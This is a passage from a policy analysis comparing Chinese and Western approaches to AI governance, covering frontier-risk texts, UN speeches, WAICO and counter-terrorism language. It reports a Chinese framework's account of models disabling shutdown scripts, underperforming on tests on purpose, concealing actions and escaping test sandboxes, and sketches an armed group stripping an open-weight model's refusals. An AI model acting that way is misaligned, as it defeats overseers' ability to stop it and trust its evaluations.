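- the sharing of information on serious cyber incidents and on failures to control an AI system
- confidential channels for employees who want to report a danger

Several of these commitments are weaker than they sound. For example, developers support outside evaluation only "where appropriate", and none has to publish a threshold. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA thought the text was too weak.

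The Dutch ministry lists nine governments and nine companies as signers, including Britain, Japan, Anthropic and OpenAI. Stanciuc counted six governments and ten companies a day after the meeting. Neither list includes China or the United States, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion. It is unclear whether France invited China. If it did, Beijing was unlikely to sign a text that a few governments had negotiated with mostly Western companies outside the UN.

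China has not signed any international text that calls for thresholds or independent testing in more detail than the Bletchley Declaration. This set it apart from the United States until January 2025, but no longer did by late 2026.

### Frontier risk in China's domestic texts

China's technical documents at home suggest more interest in frontier risk than its record abroad does. The main one is the AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding guide from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee that Sheehan and Singer call China's most influential AI standards body. The guide's second version covers loss of control, and Sheehan and Singer also found growing concern in it about the abuse of open-source models. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the committee rewrote its safety guidelines to cover a system's whole life, with technical recommendations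 for each stage. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* reports that China's internet regulator said the new version would help cooperation on AI safety through multilateral bodies, so it was also meant for foreign readers.

The third version followed on 14 September 2026. According to Xinhua's release notice, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 drafted it under the guidance of the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, and described the series as a way to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative. The Initiative's short point on testing has grown into a technical document of about 130 pages in Chinese and English.

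Its language on loss of control is blunt. In TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the drafters write that AI already shows signs of improving itself, and that its speed and direction may pass beyond what people can foresee and control. They want consensus guidelines for catastrophic risks. They also describe cases that would be familiar to any Western safety researcher:

- Some models reportedly kept working after a user ordered them to stop, by altering or disabling the script that would have shut them down.
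- Some recognised that they were in a test and performed worse on purpose, or concealed what they had done, to get a better verdict.
- Some broke out of an isolated test environment and entered real computer systems outside it in order to raise their scores.

The committee concludes that such behaviour makes an AI system harder to interrupt and its test results harder to trust. It devotes a separate part of the framework to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, and warns that an agent with a legitimate task might attack a network on its own initiative. As in the Paris Call, these dangers come from the model and do not depend on an army or a terrorist.

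TC260's text closely resembles the Paris Call on other points. It warns that users can remove the safety mechanisms of open-source models and that developers cannot repair every copy afterwards. Two months later the signers in Paris acknowledged the same risk. Both texts also treat AI-assisted cyberattacks as a leading concern. Chinese technical officials and the Western governments that signed in Paris therefore largely agree on the risks. In Digital Journal's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026), Kevin Xu, who runs an American technology hedge fund, similarly found "more similarities than differences" in the safety concerns of the two largest powers.

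TC260's list of risks inherent in AI has one entry with no Western equivalent, export controls, which it says "individual countries" use maliciously to cut off supplies of chips, software and tools. The same chapter covers models that deceive their testers. This grouping is less odd in Chinese than in English, because *anquan* covers both the safety of a model and the security of a supply. It would matter in a negotiation, though, because a foreign government that agreed to work with China on the framework's list of risks would be agreeing to a list that includes its own trade policy.

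The subject of losing control of AI has moved from technical committees to the top of China's government. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Xi's speech in Shanghai in July 2026, in which he asked for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. In September, when asked about alarming remarks from the American AI industry, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called for safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control", according to Free Press Journal's *China Calls For Global AI Governance Framework* (2026). MIRI's quotations show this shift but are not a balanced sample, because MIRI, an American research institute that considers advanced AI an extreme danger, collected them to show that China is willing to cooperate.

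China also has a counterpart to the Western safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association. It presented itself alongside the Paris summit in February 2025, though MIRI dates its founding to June. Its leading figures include the computer scientist Andrew Yao, who has warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. The association is a network of institutes and does no testing of its own, so a foreign institute that wanted to compare results would have to approach its members one by one. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a prominent Chinese institution, did publish a risk assessment of Chinese and foreign models in July 2025, with red lines for intolerable risk and yellow lines for early warning, which are thresholds in the sense of the Seoul commitments.

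### The Carolina Principles

While China's technical bodies moved towards the Western idea of AI safety, the American government moved away from it, at least in its diplomacy. The Fudan scholar lists the steps: orders to remove barriers to American leadership in AI, an order against state laws that would create a patchwork of rules, and a programme to export American chips, models and standards as one package. In September 2026 the United States also used its presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to press the other members to take a hands-off approach to AI and avoid new rules, according to Geo News' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026).

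The result was the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), which ministers adopted in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) reported that all members, including China, agreed. Under the non-binding principles, governments should apply each industry's existing rules where they can and write new ones only for "novel considerations" that existing law cannot handle. When considering regulation, officials should also weigh what would be lost by adopting a technology late or not at all.

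A frontier model would arguably raise novel considerations, so a government could pass strict testing rules and say that it had followed the principles. But the G20 ministers did not mention frontier models, loss of control, incident reports or limits on release. The testing they support is mostly meant to bring products to market, for example in regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out a technology under supervision with some rules suspended. In the accompanying statement, they affirm that consumers will decide through free competition which AI models best meet their needs, but consumers cannot judge whether a model would help a stranger make a toxin.

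China had reasons to agree. The principles call on members to "preserve national sovereignty" in governing technology and to support domestic technological capabilities, language that would fit easily into the 2023 Initiative. They also create no new body with the power to inspect. But China did not get everything it wanted. The text does not criticise export controls, and the statement criticises forced technology transfer and unnecessary rules that keep data inside a country, both standard American complaints about China.

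In the same week, China accepted only part of a G20 finance statement because it objected to passages on trade imbalances and debt, according to MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026). Its delegates were evidently willing to hold out on language that mattered to them, so China's agreement was not mere politeness. They either did not ask for any language on frontier risk or did not think it worth holding out for. Twelve days later, TC260 published its warning about self-improving AI.

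At Chapel Hill, the leading Western power asked for as few new rules as possible, and China went along without raising weapons or terrorists in the agreed text. The critics' claim about military framing does not account for this case, because it assumes that the West asks for rules on models and China changes the subject.

### Whether anyone enforces the safety language

Sceptics think China's warnings about loss of control commit it to little. The framework is guidance, so a company could ignore it without breaking any law. Its drafters call innovation the "first priority", which suggests that regulators should favour growth when it conflicts with safety. The rules Chinese regulators do enforce have mainly concerned political content. China has also avoided international commitments that would let others check on it. On this view, officials talk about catastrophe because it makes them sound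 responsible and because a UN-led global debate would take years.

The conduct of Chinese companies gives the sceptics some support. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments but does not appear to have published its thresholds by the February 2025 deadline, although it was not the only signer to miss it.

The defenders first point to how guidance works in China. In a broadcast interview, published as text in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, conceded that the third framework is not compulsory. He called it a ruler that regulators can hold against a company when they supervise it. Companies therefore have reason to comply before anyone orders them to. How strong that reason is depends on whether inspectors actually use the framework to assess companies on loss of control, and Wen gave no example of this.

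The binding rules provide a better argument. Since August 2023, a company that wants to offer the Chinese public a generative AI service able to influence opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The United States has no comparable requirement, and its arrangement for government access before release is voluntary. Chinese regulators could add tests for dangerous capabilities to this existing procedure without waiting for a new law. The sceptics are right that the procedure grew out of censorship, but the government can use the same power that lets it hold back a chatbot over political answers to block one that gives instructions for making nerve gas.

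China's defenders can add that most Western promises are voluntary too. Companies set their own risk thresholds after the Seoul summit, and the Paris Call leaves much of the outside testing to developers' judgment. But the European Union has put the main duties into law, and California's SB 53, of September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks with risk thresholds and to report critical safety incidents. This defense is therefore stronger when China is compared with the US federal government than with the EU or California.

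The sceptics' remaining arguments are mostly about evidence. The British institute publishes its test results for named models, so outsiders can see which dangers it looked for. Chinese regulators do not publish their security assessments, and there appears to be no public case in which they delayed a model because it was too capable.

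## China's statements at the United Nations

China has sent delegations to only a few AI summits, but its diplomats publish more than one UN speech a day on average, enough text to measure how often they connect AI with war.

### What Chinese diplomats talk about

For *Framing AI at the UN*, a policy brief from the University of Łódź in Poland, Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło (2026) collected 794 speeches from 2024 and 2025, in the original Chinese, from the website of China's permanent mission to the UN. They sorted passages into seven themes using MAXQDA, a program for marking up texts by theme. They then counted the passages under each theme and those that fell under two.

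| Theme | Passages | Share of all passages | Overlaps with AI | Share of AI overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 2,764 | 32.7% | 165 | 40.0% |
| Society | 1,939 | 22.9% | 36 | 8.7% |
| Security and military | 1,930 | 22.8% | 54 | 13.1% |
| Governance | 645 | 7.6% | 121 | 29.4% |
| Economy | 619 | 7.3% | 29 | 7.0% |
| AI | 322 | 3.8% | | |
| Hegemony and the West | 232 | 2.7% | 7 | 1.7% |

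Development is the most common topic both in Chinese diplomats' speeches as a whole and in their passages on AI. When they discuss AI, they talk more about governance and less about security than usual. Governance rises from 8% of everything they talk about to 29% of the overlaps with AI, while security falls from 23% to 13%.

Military AI must account for even fewer than the 54 security overlaps, because the security theme is much broader than military matters. Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło say the link between AI and security increasingly concerns cybersecurity, data protection and the resilience of systems. Because *anquan* means both "security" and "safety", the theme may also include some passages about unsafe models.

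Chinese diplomats also mostly keep AI apart from great-power rivalry. Only seven passages mention both, or eight when the researchers include references to the United States in the rivalry theme. The brief counts 232 passages on that theme in a table and 196 in the text, but the overlap with AI is tiny either way. The overlap may understate the rivalry, since the brief also quotes speeches against "small circles" and "decoupling", which are complaints about American policy that do not name the United States.

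A count like this can correct an impression drawn from a few memorable speeches, but it doesn't show whether China is unusual, because it includes no comparable count of American or British speeches. It also gives a routine phrase the same weight as a proposal that China spent months negotiating. The speeches appear to come from the mission in New York, so the weapons talks in Geneva are probably missing, and including them would raise the military share.

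The brief's main conclusion is that China deliberately uses vague terms such as "fairness" and "people-centred development" to win broad support without accepting specific legal duties. This is an interpretation of the speeches, since motives cannot be inferred from the numbers. It is plausible, but any diplomat who needs the agreement of 193 governments has reason to be vague. The brief's list of topics missing from the speeches, including domestic surveillance, data governance and enforcement, is better supported.

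The closest comparable work, Qiao-Franco and van Beek's reading of Chinese policy documents, points the same way.

### Two debates in the Security Council

Britain convened the Security Council's first debate on AI in July 2023. According to the official record, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, began with privacy, false information, inequality and jobs, and then singled out misuse by terrorists and extremists. He proposed five principles: ethics first, safety and controllability, fairness, openness, and peaceful use. Although the Council deals with war and peace, he did not mention military AI until the end of the fifth principle, where he opposed using AI to seek military hegemony.

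His second principle was close to safety-centred governance. He wanted AI systems to be evaluated throughout their life cycle and people to be able to "press the pause button at critical moments". He also said leading technology companies should avoid developing or using risky technologies that may have serious negative consequences, which, taken literally, would limit development as well as release.

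Neither Western speaker proposed anything as strict. The American representative, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, described voluntary guidelines for companies and a White House meeting with AI developers. He also asked every government to endorse the American declaration on military AI. By a rough count, four of his 23 sentences were about military use, compared with about four of Zhang's nearly fifty. The British foreign secretary, James Cleverly, spoke early in his statement about deterrence, strategic stability and weapons of mass destruction. But he also announced the Bletchley summit, which within four months had produced a text that governments could sign. Zhang's principles contained no commitments.

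Zhang's sharpest criticism was about trade. In the official English record, he accused "certain developed countries" of obstructing other countries' technological development. The South China Morning Post's *China hits out at ‘a certain country’* quoted him in the singular, which points more clearly to the United States.

South Korea convened a second major debate in September 2025. The account in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025) is an automatic transcript, so its exact wording is less reliable. China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, put human welfare first, access to technology second and weapons third. Under the second heading, he attacked decoupling and trade barriers. Under the third, he asked for AI to remain under human control, for governments to prevent lethal weapons that operate without human intervention, and for major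 countries in particular to be prudent. He later mentioned China's 2021 paper on military AI. About four of his roughly thirty sentences concerned weapons or armies, a larger share than in Zhang's speech.

Ma also left out Zhang's points about testing, the pause button and the duties of leading companies. This gives the critics some support, since China weakened its language on models but not on weapons. Ma could have drawn on the second version of China's AI safety framework, which had come out nine days earlier.

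But neither Western government proposed rules on models, so Ma was not diverting the Council from such a proposal. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI. He listed "so-called existential risk" among the obstacles to progress and promoted AI that would help soldiers make faster decisions.

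Britain was more worried. In *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*, its deputy prime minister, Lammy, warned that "superintelligence is on the horizon", meaning AI far more capable than people. He spoke of new chemical and biological weapons and of unintended escalation, and praised Britain's AI Security Institute. He proposed resilience as the remedy and did not ask the Council for testing rules, risk thresholds or incident reports.

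Yoshua Bengio, an invited scientist, made the strongest case for safety-centred rules. He called for international red lines and for governments to have much more insight into what developers are doing. UN Secretary-General António Guterres made human control over the use of force the first of his four priorities. Ma's speech focused less on weapons than Guterres's remarks did.

### Why the emphasis changes with the forum

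The Security Council's agenda is limited to international peace and security, so speakers there have to connect AI with that subject. Some members objected to treating AI as a security issue in 2023. Brazil's ambassador said it was premature to look at AI mainly in terms of security, because most of its effects would come from peaceful uses. He thought the General Assembly, where every country has a seat, was better suited to a long discussion.

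Most of the Assembly's members are developing countries that build no frontier models and worry more about being left without the technology than about its dangers. They say so even in the Council. In the 2025 debate, Algeria's foreign minister pointed out that Africa has 18% of the world's people but 1% of the world's capacity to store and process data. Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism". A delegation that wants these governments' support will talk about training, computing power and fair access.

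China's own proposals are therefore a better guide to its priorities than its Council speeches, because there its diplomats chose the subject.

### Resolution 78/311 and the Global Dialogue

On 1 July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted China's resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*, without a vote. Capacity-building means the training, equipment and money a country needs to use AI and develop its own. The resolution promotes all of these but does not address military applications, according to a summary by the American Society of International Law.

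The United States supported China's resolution, which was mainly about who should have AI systems, and more than 140 countries sponsored it. In March 2024 the General Assembly had adopted an American resolution, also without a vote, that was mainly about what AI systems should be like. It asked for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and Mishra (2024), in *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, stressed its emphasis on human rights. According to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2024), China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called the two resolutions complementary and said he appreciated the American role.

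China's resolution was also useful in its dispute with the United States. It called for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" from the design of AI to its use. ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* reported that Fu used the occasion to criticise American limits on investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. Fu, a former arms control chief, also told reporters that the military side of AI was very important, but the resolution was about civilian AI.

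China followed up on the resolution within two months by holding a workshop in Shanghai with the UN Secretariat for nearly forty countries, according to a speech by Wang Yi that Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło quote. A year later, Pakistan's defence minister told the Council that the resolution was a landmark achievement.

In August 2025 the Assembly created an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where all governments can discuss rules, and an independent scientific panel to advise them. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations. China welcomed both bodies, and at the Dialogue's launch in New York that September, Ma called it a significant step forward. *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that he first asked for sovereign equality, with equal participation, equal decision-making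 and equal benefits. A day earlier, in the Council, Kratsios had rejected international control. Washington's hostility let China present itself as the UN's main supporter among the AI powers without offering any new limit on its own developers.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also founded its own international body. Premier Li Qiang proposed it at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). At the same conference, China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan. Most of the plan's thirteen points concern innovation, infrastructure, data, energy, standards and help for developing countries, and none concerns military AI. In the one point on safety, China calls for risk testing, tiered management and the sharing of information about threats.

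Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with Guterres present. Its stated aim is to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founders include Brazil, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Russia. In August, SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) reported that eight more countries had joined and that its leadership and governance were still unsettled.

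WAICO had 38 founding members by November, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). China was the first to ratify the agreement, on 6 November. The organization was still preparing to become fully operational, so it is too early to say whether WAICO will write safety standards, train officials or mainly promote Chinese technology.

Xi Jinping spoke in Shanghai the day after the signing. His speech, published as *Full text* (Xi, 2026), made four main points, on openness and innovation, risk, respect for different civilizations, and global governance. He did not mention armies, weapons or terrorists. On risk, he asked for laws and monitoring to keep AI "always under human control", then objected to "overstretching the national security concept", which is how Chinese officials usually criticise export controls. Near the end, he called for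 preventing loss of control.

That was his first known reference to loss of control over AI specifically, according to Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, one of several experts in DigiChina's *Forum*, published at Stanford University. She thought it unclear whether Chinese leaders share the international safety community's worry that a model may pursue goals of its own. "Control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control or independence from foreign suppliers. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, noticed that Xi gave AI's risks a prominent place, whereas earlier leaders' remarks tended to leave safety to the end. She thought this was because Chinese models now approach the frontier, and a country that wants to lead has to address other countries' concerns about its models.

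Xi also made promises to developing countries:

- 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes over five years
- AI application centres with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations
- an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries

These are useful but fairly small. The training provides a thousand places a year for more than a hundred developing countries, an average of fewer than ten per country.

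### Votes and venues

The criticism that China talks about development to win the votes of the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) fits this record better than the charge about military risk. On this reading, China favours the UN because each country there has one vote and many of them are sympathetic. Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło ask how far China's support for multilateralism is simply "a strategic choice of venue". Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, also sees a commercial motive, and her contribution to DigiChina describes WAICO as a way to steer developing countries towards Chinese AI technology.

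This criticism also matters for the safety of frontier models. If the main problem is unequal access, the remedy is for rich countries to share technology and lift export controls, which would not require developers to test models or hold any back. The Łódź researchers similarly write that China's emphasis on development moves attention away from regulatory constraints.

China's defenders reply that these countries are at risk of exclusion and that China is offering them something. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), by CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, praises WAICO for strengthening these countries' voice. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, thinks such offers probably matter more to countries without frontier labs, which are most of the world. The United States courts the same governments, and Kratsios used his Council speech to advertise the American AI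 export programme.

WAICO makes China's appeal to the UN harder to take at face value, although the defenders are right that a self-interested offer can still be a good one. WAICO operates outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026), and China hosts its headquarters. In 2025 Ma wanted the UN to play a "central role" in governing AI, but in Shanghai Xi asked countries to recognise the UN's "important role". The difference may only be one of wording. Still, China evidently does not regard the UN as the only legitimate place to work on AI, despite what it tells other countries about exclusive clubs.

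So far, developing countries have been more willing to support China's wording than to join its organization, WAICO. It has 38 members, little more than a quarter of the number of countries that sponsored resolution 78/311. A treaty requires more of a government than a resolution does, and WAICO is only months old. Schaefer wrote in July that she would not be convinced until a broader range of countries signed.

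Seeking other countries' votes does not fully explain what China does at the UN. When it abstained in votes on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, it gave up an easy chance to side with a majority that included many developing countries.

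## Terrorist misuse in China's proposals

China's standing position on terrorist use of AI is a single sentence in the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs asks countries to work together against the "misuse and malicious use" of AI by "terrorists, extreme forces, and transnational organized criminal groups". The accusation that China steers AI talks towards terrorism is based largely on this sentence and its later versions.

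### One sentence and its later versions

The sentence on terrorist misuse takes up 26 of the Initiative's roughly 900 words in English, and the next sentence, on military AI, is about as long. The points on equal access to the technology and on the role of developing countries total about 180 words.

The *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, 2024), issued at a conference China hosted in July 2024, changed the wording to say that participants would stop the same three groups from using AI "for illegal activities". This is potentially broader than "malicious" use, because a government can make almost any activity illegal, whereas "malicious" implies an intent to do harm.

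China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), issued a year later, omits that sentence and opposes misuse only in general terms. It also proposes systems for tracing AI services and technical safety guidelines for open-source communities. Either measure could hinder terrorists, though neither mentions them.

The sentence reappeared in July 2026 as the tenth of fifteen points in Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), which added a call for global "crisis management and emergency response mechanisms". This was the first practical addition in nearly three years, but China did not say who would run these mechanisms or what kind of incident would activate them. At the conference, Xi himself warned only of "abuses and malicious use".

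Zhang Jun singled out terrorist misuse at the Security Council in 2023. Ma Zhaoxu raised it again in September 2025, when CoinGeek, a cryptocurrency news site, quoted his warning about "terrorist groups, extremist forces and transnational criminal networks". The official summary from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025), omits the warning and keeps only a vaguer phrase about "non-traditional security risks", which suggests that terrorism was not the government's main message.

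China's papers on military AI say even less about terrorist misuse. The UN resolution of 2024 lists "proliferation to non-State actors" among the dangers, but in its reply China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote only of "proliferation risks". The arms control white paper from China's State Council Information Office mentions terrorism, extremism and cross-border crime together, but in the section on conventional weapons, next to the illicit arms trade. The three terms are evidently a stock phrase in Chinese security diplomacy, which drafters can attach to almost any danger.

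| Chinese text | Terrorists | Military AI | Access and development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | One sentence | One sentence | Two full points and parts of others |
| Shanghai Declaration, July 2024 | Half a sentence | Nothing | The longest of five parts |
| Submission on military AI, April 2025 | Nothing | The whole text | Brief mentions |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | Nothing | Nothing | Most of thirteen points |
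| Arms control white paper, November 2025 | Nothing in the part on AI | Four paragraphs | One sentence in the part on AI |
| Xi's Shanghai speech, July 2026 | Nothing | Nothing | Most of the speech |
| Chair's statement, July 2026 | One point of fifteen | Nothing | About half the points |

Counter-terrorism therefore recurs in China's AI diplomacy as a single sentence, not as a leading theme. The critics do have a small point, because China's general texts stopped including the sentence on military AI after 2023 but repeated the one on terrorists twice.

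### AI in the counter-terrorism bodies

If China wanted to build AI rules around terrorism, it would probably start with the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), a group of ten states that also includes India, Iran, Pakistan and Russia and has a permanent anti-terrorist body. SCO leaders habitually treat "terrorism, separatism and extremism" as one problem. China's sentence on AI lists organised criminals instead of separatists, which probably makes it easier for other governments to accept.

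China chaired the Shanghai Cooperation Organization in 2024 and 2025 and hosted its summit in Tianjin. The leaders' Tianjin Declaration discusses terrorism at length under security, and AI much later, alongside education and science. It affirms that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, and promises joint efforts to guard against its risks. A passage on information security mentions cyberterrorism but not AI. The leaders of every member except India also issued a separate statement on AI, translated in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. That statement covers infrastructure, training, investment and technical standards, and does not mention terrorists.

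So China did not get its own sentence into the SCO's texts in the year it held the chair, even though the SCO was the organisation most likely to welcome it. The SCO works by consensus, so another member may have objected, but it is hard to think of one with a reason to.

Terrorism and AI moved closer together in SCO statements in 2026, when Kyrgyzstan held the chair. In July, the foreign ministers' statement still discussed terrorism without linking it to AI (SCO, 2026). In the Bishkek Declaration of 1 September, the leaders condemned the use of the internet for terrorism, separatism and extremism. In the next sentence they said that nobody may abuse AI to endanger people's lives and health or to harm a state's sovereignty, security and territorial integrity. That sentence does not mention terrorists, but separatism is a threat to territorial integrity.

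China's own offers in Bishkek were for development, including an AI application centre and 100 technology projects over three years, according to CADE's *SCO expands cooperation on AI, computing and information security* (2026). The summit also approved rules for a new centre against security threats, according to the SCO's *The 26th Meeting of the Council of Heads of State* (2026). The centre will have separate units for information security and transnational organised crime, so SCO police forces could come to compare cases of AI misuse there. Members were still calling for it to start work.

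BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China, has a working group on counter-terrorism. In its white paper, China says it contributed to a BRICS roadmap on information technology security, which covers emergency response and law enforcement, among other subjects. The AI statement that BRICS leaders issued in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025 is mainly about the UN's role, digital sovereignty and fair access.

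In October 2022, under India's chairmanship, the Security Council's Counter-Terrorism Committee adopted the Delhi Declaration on terrorists' use of new technologies. The committee has the same fifteen members as the Council, including China, which accepted the declaration, though India had set the agenda. The declaration concentrates on the internet and social media, fundraising and payments, and drones, rather than AI. The committee followed it with guiding principles on drones in 2023 and on financing in 2025.

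The UN's Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy, which the General Assembly first adopted in 2006, is an even weaker guide to what China wants, because all member states negotiate it. They adopted the latest version on 1 July 2026. Alexander Zuev, the acting head of the UN's counter-terrorism office, announced this that day at an event with the SCO's anti-terrorist body, according to a UN transcript (2026). He praised the SCO's work as an example of regional support for the strategy.

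The sentence on terrorists appears in texts that China drafted alone or that came from conferences it hosted, rather than in texts it merely joined. This difference does not support the critics. Most of the texts with the sentence are general documents about civilian AI, and China has not made AI a priority in counterterrorism bodies.

### How Western testers approach the same danger

Western governments also worry about terrorists, but they usually start by assessing the model. Their testers ask whether it would give someone without special training real help with a biological, chemical or cyber attack. Because much dangerous information is already in libraries and on the internet, a model adds little by repeating a textbook, but it may add a lot by identifying why an experiment failed and suggesting a correction.

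A common test for biology gives one group of people internet access and another group internet access plus a model. Experts then score both groups' work without knowing who had the model. Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran a version of this test for *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024). Teams playing attackers wrote plans, and those with a model did not do significantly better. Models soon improved, and in May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help a novice with biological weapons. For cyberattacks, testers often let the model attack a practice network by itself and see how far it gets.

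The results are supposed to have consequences for the developer. The Seoul commitments tie the results to risk thresholds, and the EU's AI Act requires developers to reduce such risks even if no one has misused the model yet.

These tests cover only part of what a terrorist might do with AI. Armed groups can use an ordinary chatbot to translate propaganda, write to recruits or invent a charity to raise money, and testing whether a model helps novices make pathogens would not detect these uses. A group with a trained chemist may also get more from a model than a novice would. China's sentence covers all of these uses because it applies to any misuse by the people it names, but it does not specify anything developers can measure.

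Western governments also have a separate counter-terrorism approach to AI, which is closer to China's. *Terrorism, Extremism, Disinformation and Artificial Intelligence* (Gandhi, 2024) is a primer for a working group on online terrorist and extremist content, made up of ministries and regulators from liberal democracies. The difference from China is that some Western governments have also put duties on developers.

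### An armed group with an open-weight model

Suppose a Chinese company publishes a capable open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and run a private copy. An armed group retrains its copy to stop refusing dangerous requests and uses it to break into the control system of a regional power grid. The company doesn't notice because the group never contacts its servers.

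Under safety-centred governance, most safety work happens before a model's weights are published. The company or an outside institute removes the model's refusals, as an attacker would, and measures how much the model helps unskilled people attack a control system. If the result exceeds the threshold, the company keeps the weights private. It can still sell access through its own servers, where it can watch for abuse and close accounts. The EU's rules would apply if the company offered the model in Europe, because the exemption for open-source models does not cover the most capable ones.

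If the company published the weights anyway and the attack followed, this approach would help much less. A developer covered by California's law would have fifteen days after discovering a sufficiently serious incident to report it. The report might help others prepare, but nobody could recall the copies of the weights.

China's sentence on terrorists calls for action by governments, not by the company that published the model. It becomes useful only once somebody suspects a terrorist group. Police and intelligence services would then look for the group's members, share information across borders and cut off its money. Under the 2026 version, governments would also need a global emergency mechanism, which does not yet exist.

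Together, other parts of the same chair's statement cover both the company and the armed group. China wants leading AI companies to give their models "necessary guardrails" and deploy frontier models safely, partly because of the threat to electricity and other infrastructure. It also wants open-source development to proceed "in a responsible manner". But guardrails would not stop this group, which has removed them, and China's own AI Safety Governance Framework acknowledges that users can do this. Withholding the weights would have worked, but China does not ask for it.

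Directly after its sentences on terrorists and armies, the 2023 Initiative calls for AI technologies to be available to the public "under open-source terms", which could make terrorist misuse harder to prevent. The United States has a similar problem, since the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan also encouraged open-weight models.

China may soon tighten its domestic rules on open-source models. Kendra Schaefer wrote for DigiChina in July 2026 that open release becomes riskier as models grow more powerful, and she expected more testing before release and tighter rules on what Chinese companies can publish. Rebecca Arcesati pointed to media reports of possible restrictions on access to Chinese open-source models, but could not tell whether the motive was safety or a fear of losing know-how to foreigners. Misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors was also a possible subject for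 the 2026 US-China talks, according to Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders' summit*.

### Who counts as a terrorist

Police can cooperate against terrorists only if they agree on who the terrorists are, and human rights groups object to how China defines terrorism. China's Counter-Terrorism Law of 2015 covers both advocacy and acts that use means such as violence, sabotage or intimidation for political or ideological ends. The rules on extremism are broader. In Xinjiang, the home region of the mostly Muslim Uyghurs, regulations from 2017 list face veils, "abnormal" beards and refusing to watch state television among the signs of extremism.

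The authorities used these categories to justify AI-assisted policing. Xinjiang's police collected data from checkpoints, phones and cameras, some with facial recognition, in a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which flagged people for investigation. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the officers' mobile app and found, in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), that people could come under suspicion for using too much electricity or avoiding the front door.

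In 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the *China Cables*, leaked documents from the same campaign. According to one of them, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" centres and placed another 706 in criminal detention. In August 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that such detentions may amount to crimes against humanity and criticised China's definitions of terrorism and extremism as vague.

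The worry is that a shared commitment against "extreme forces" in AI rules would give this system international approval. Chinese officials could, for example, ask a foreign AI company for the chat records of a Uyghur exile who translates religious texts, citing the commitment. China's sentence does not require companies to hand over such records today, so the objection is that it might lead to such a requirement.

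The SCO gives some idea of what that might look like. Its members have had a convention against extremism since 2017, and in Tianjin they adopted a programme against extremist ideology for 2026 to 2030 and noted the results of a joint counter-terrorism exercise held in Xinjiang in July 2024. At their July 2026 meeting, the foreign ministers called attempts to "discredit the government agencies" of member states unacceptable. The leaders repeated this in the Bishkek Declaration, directly after a sentence on fighting terrorism. Under that principle, a report like the one by Human Rights Watch would count as interference.

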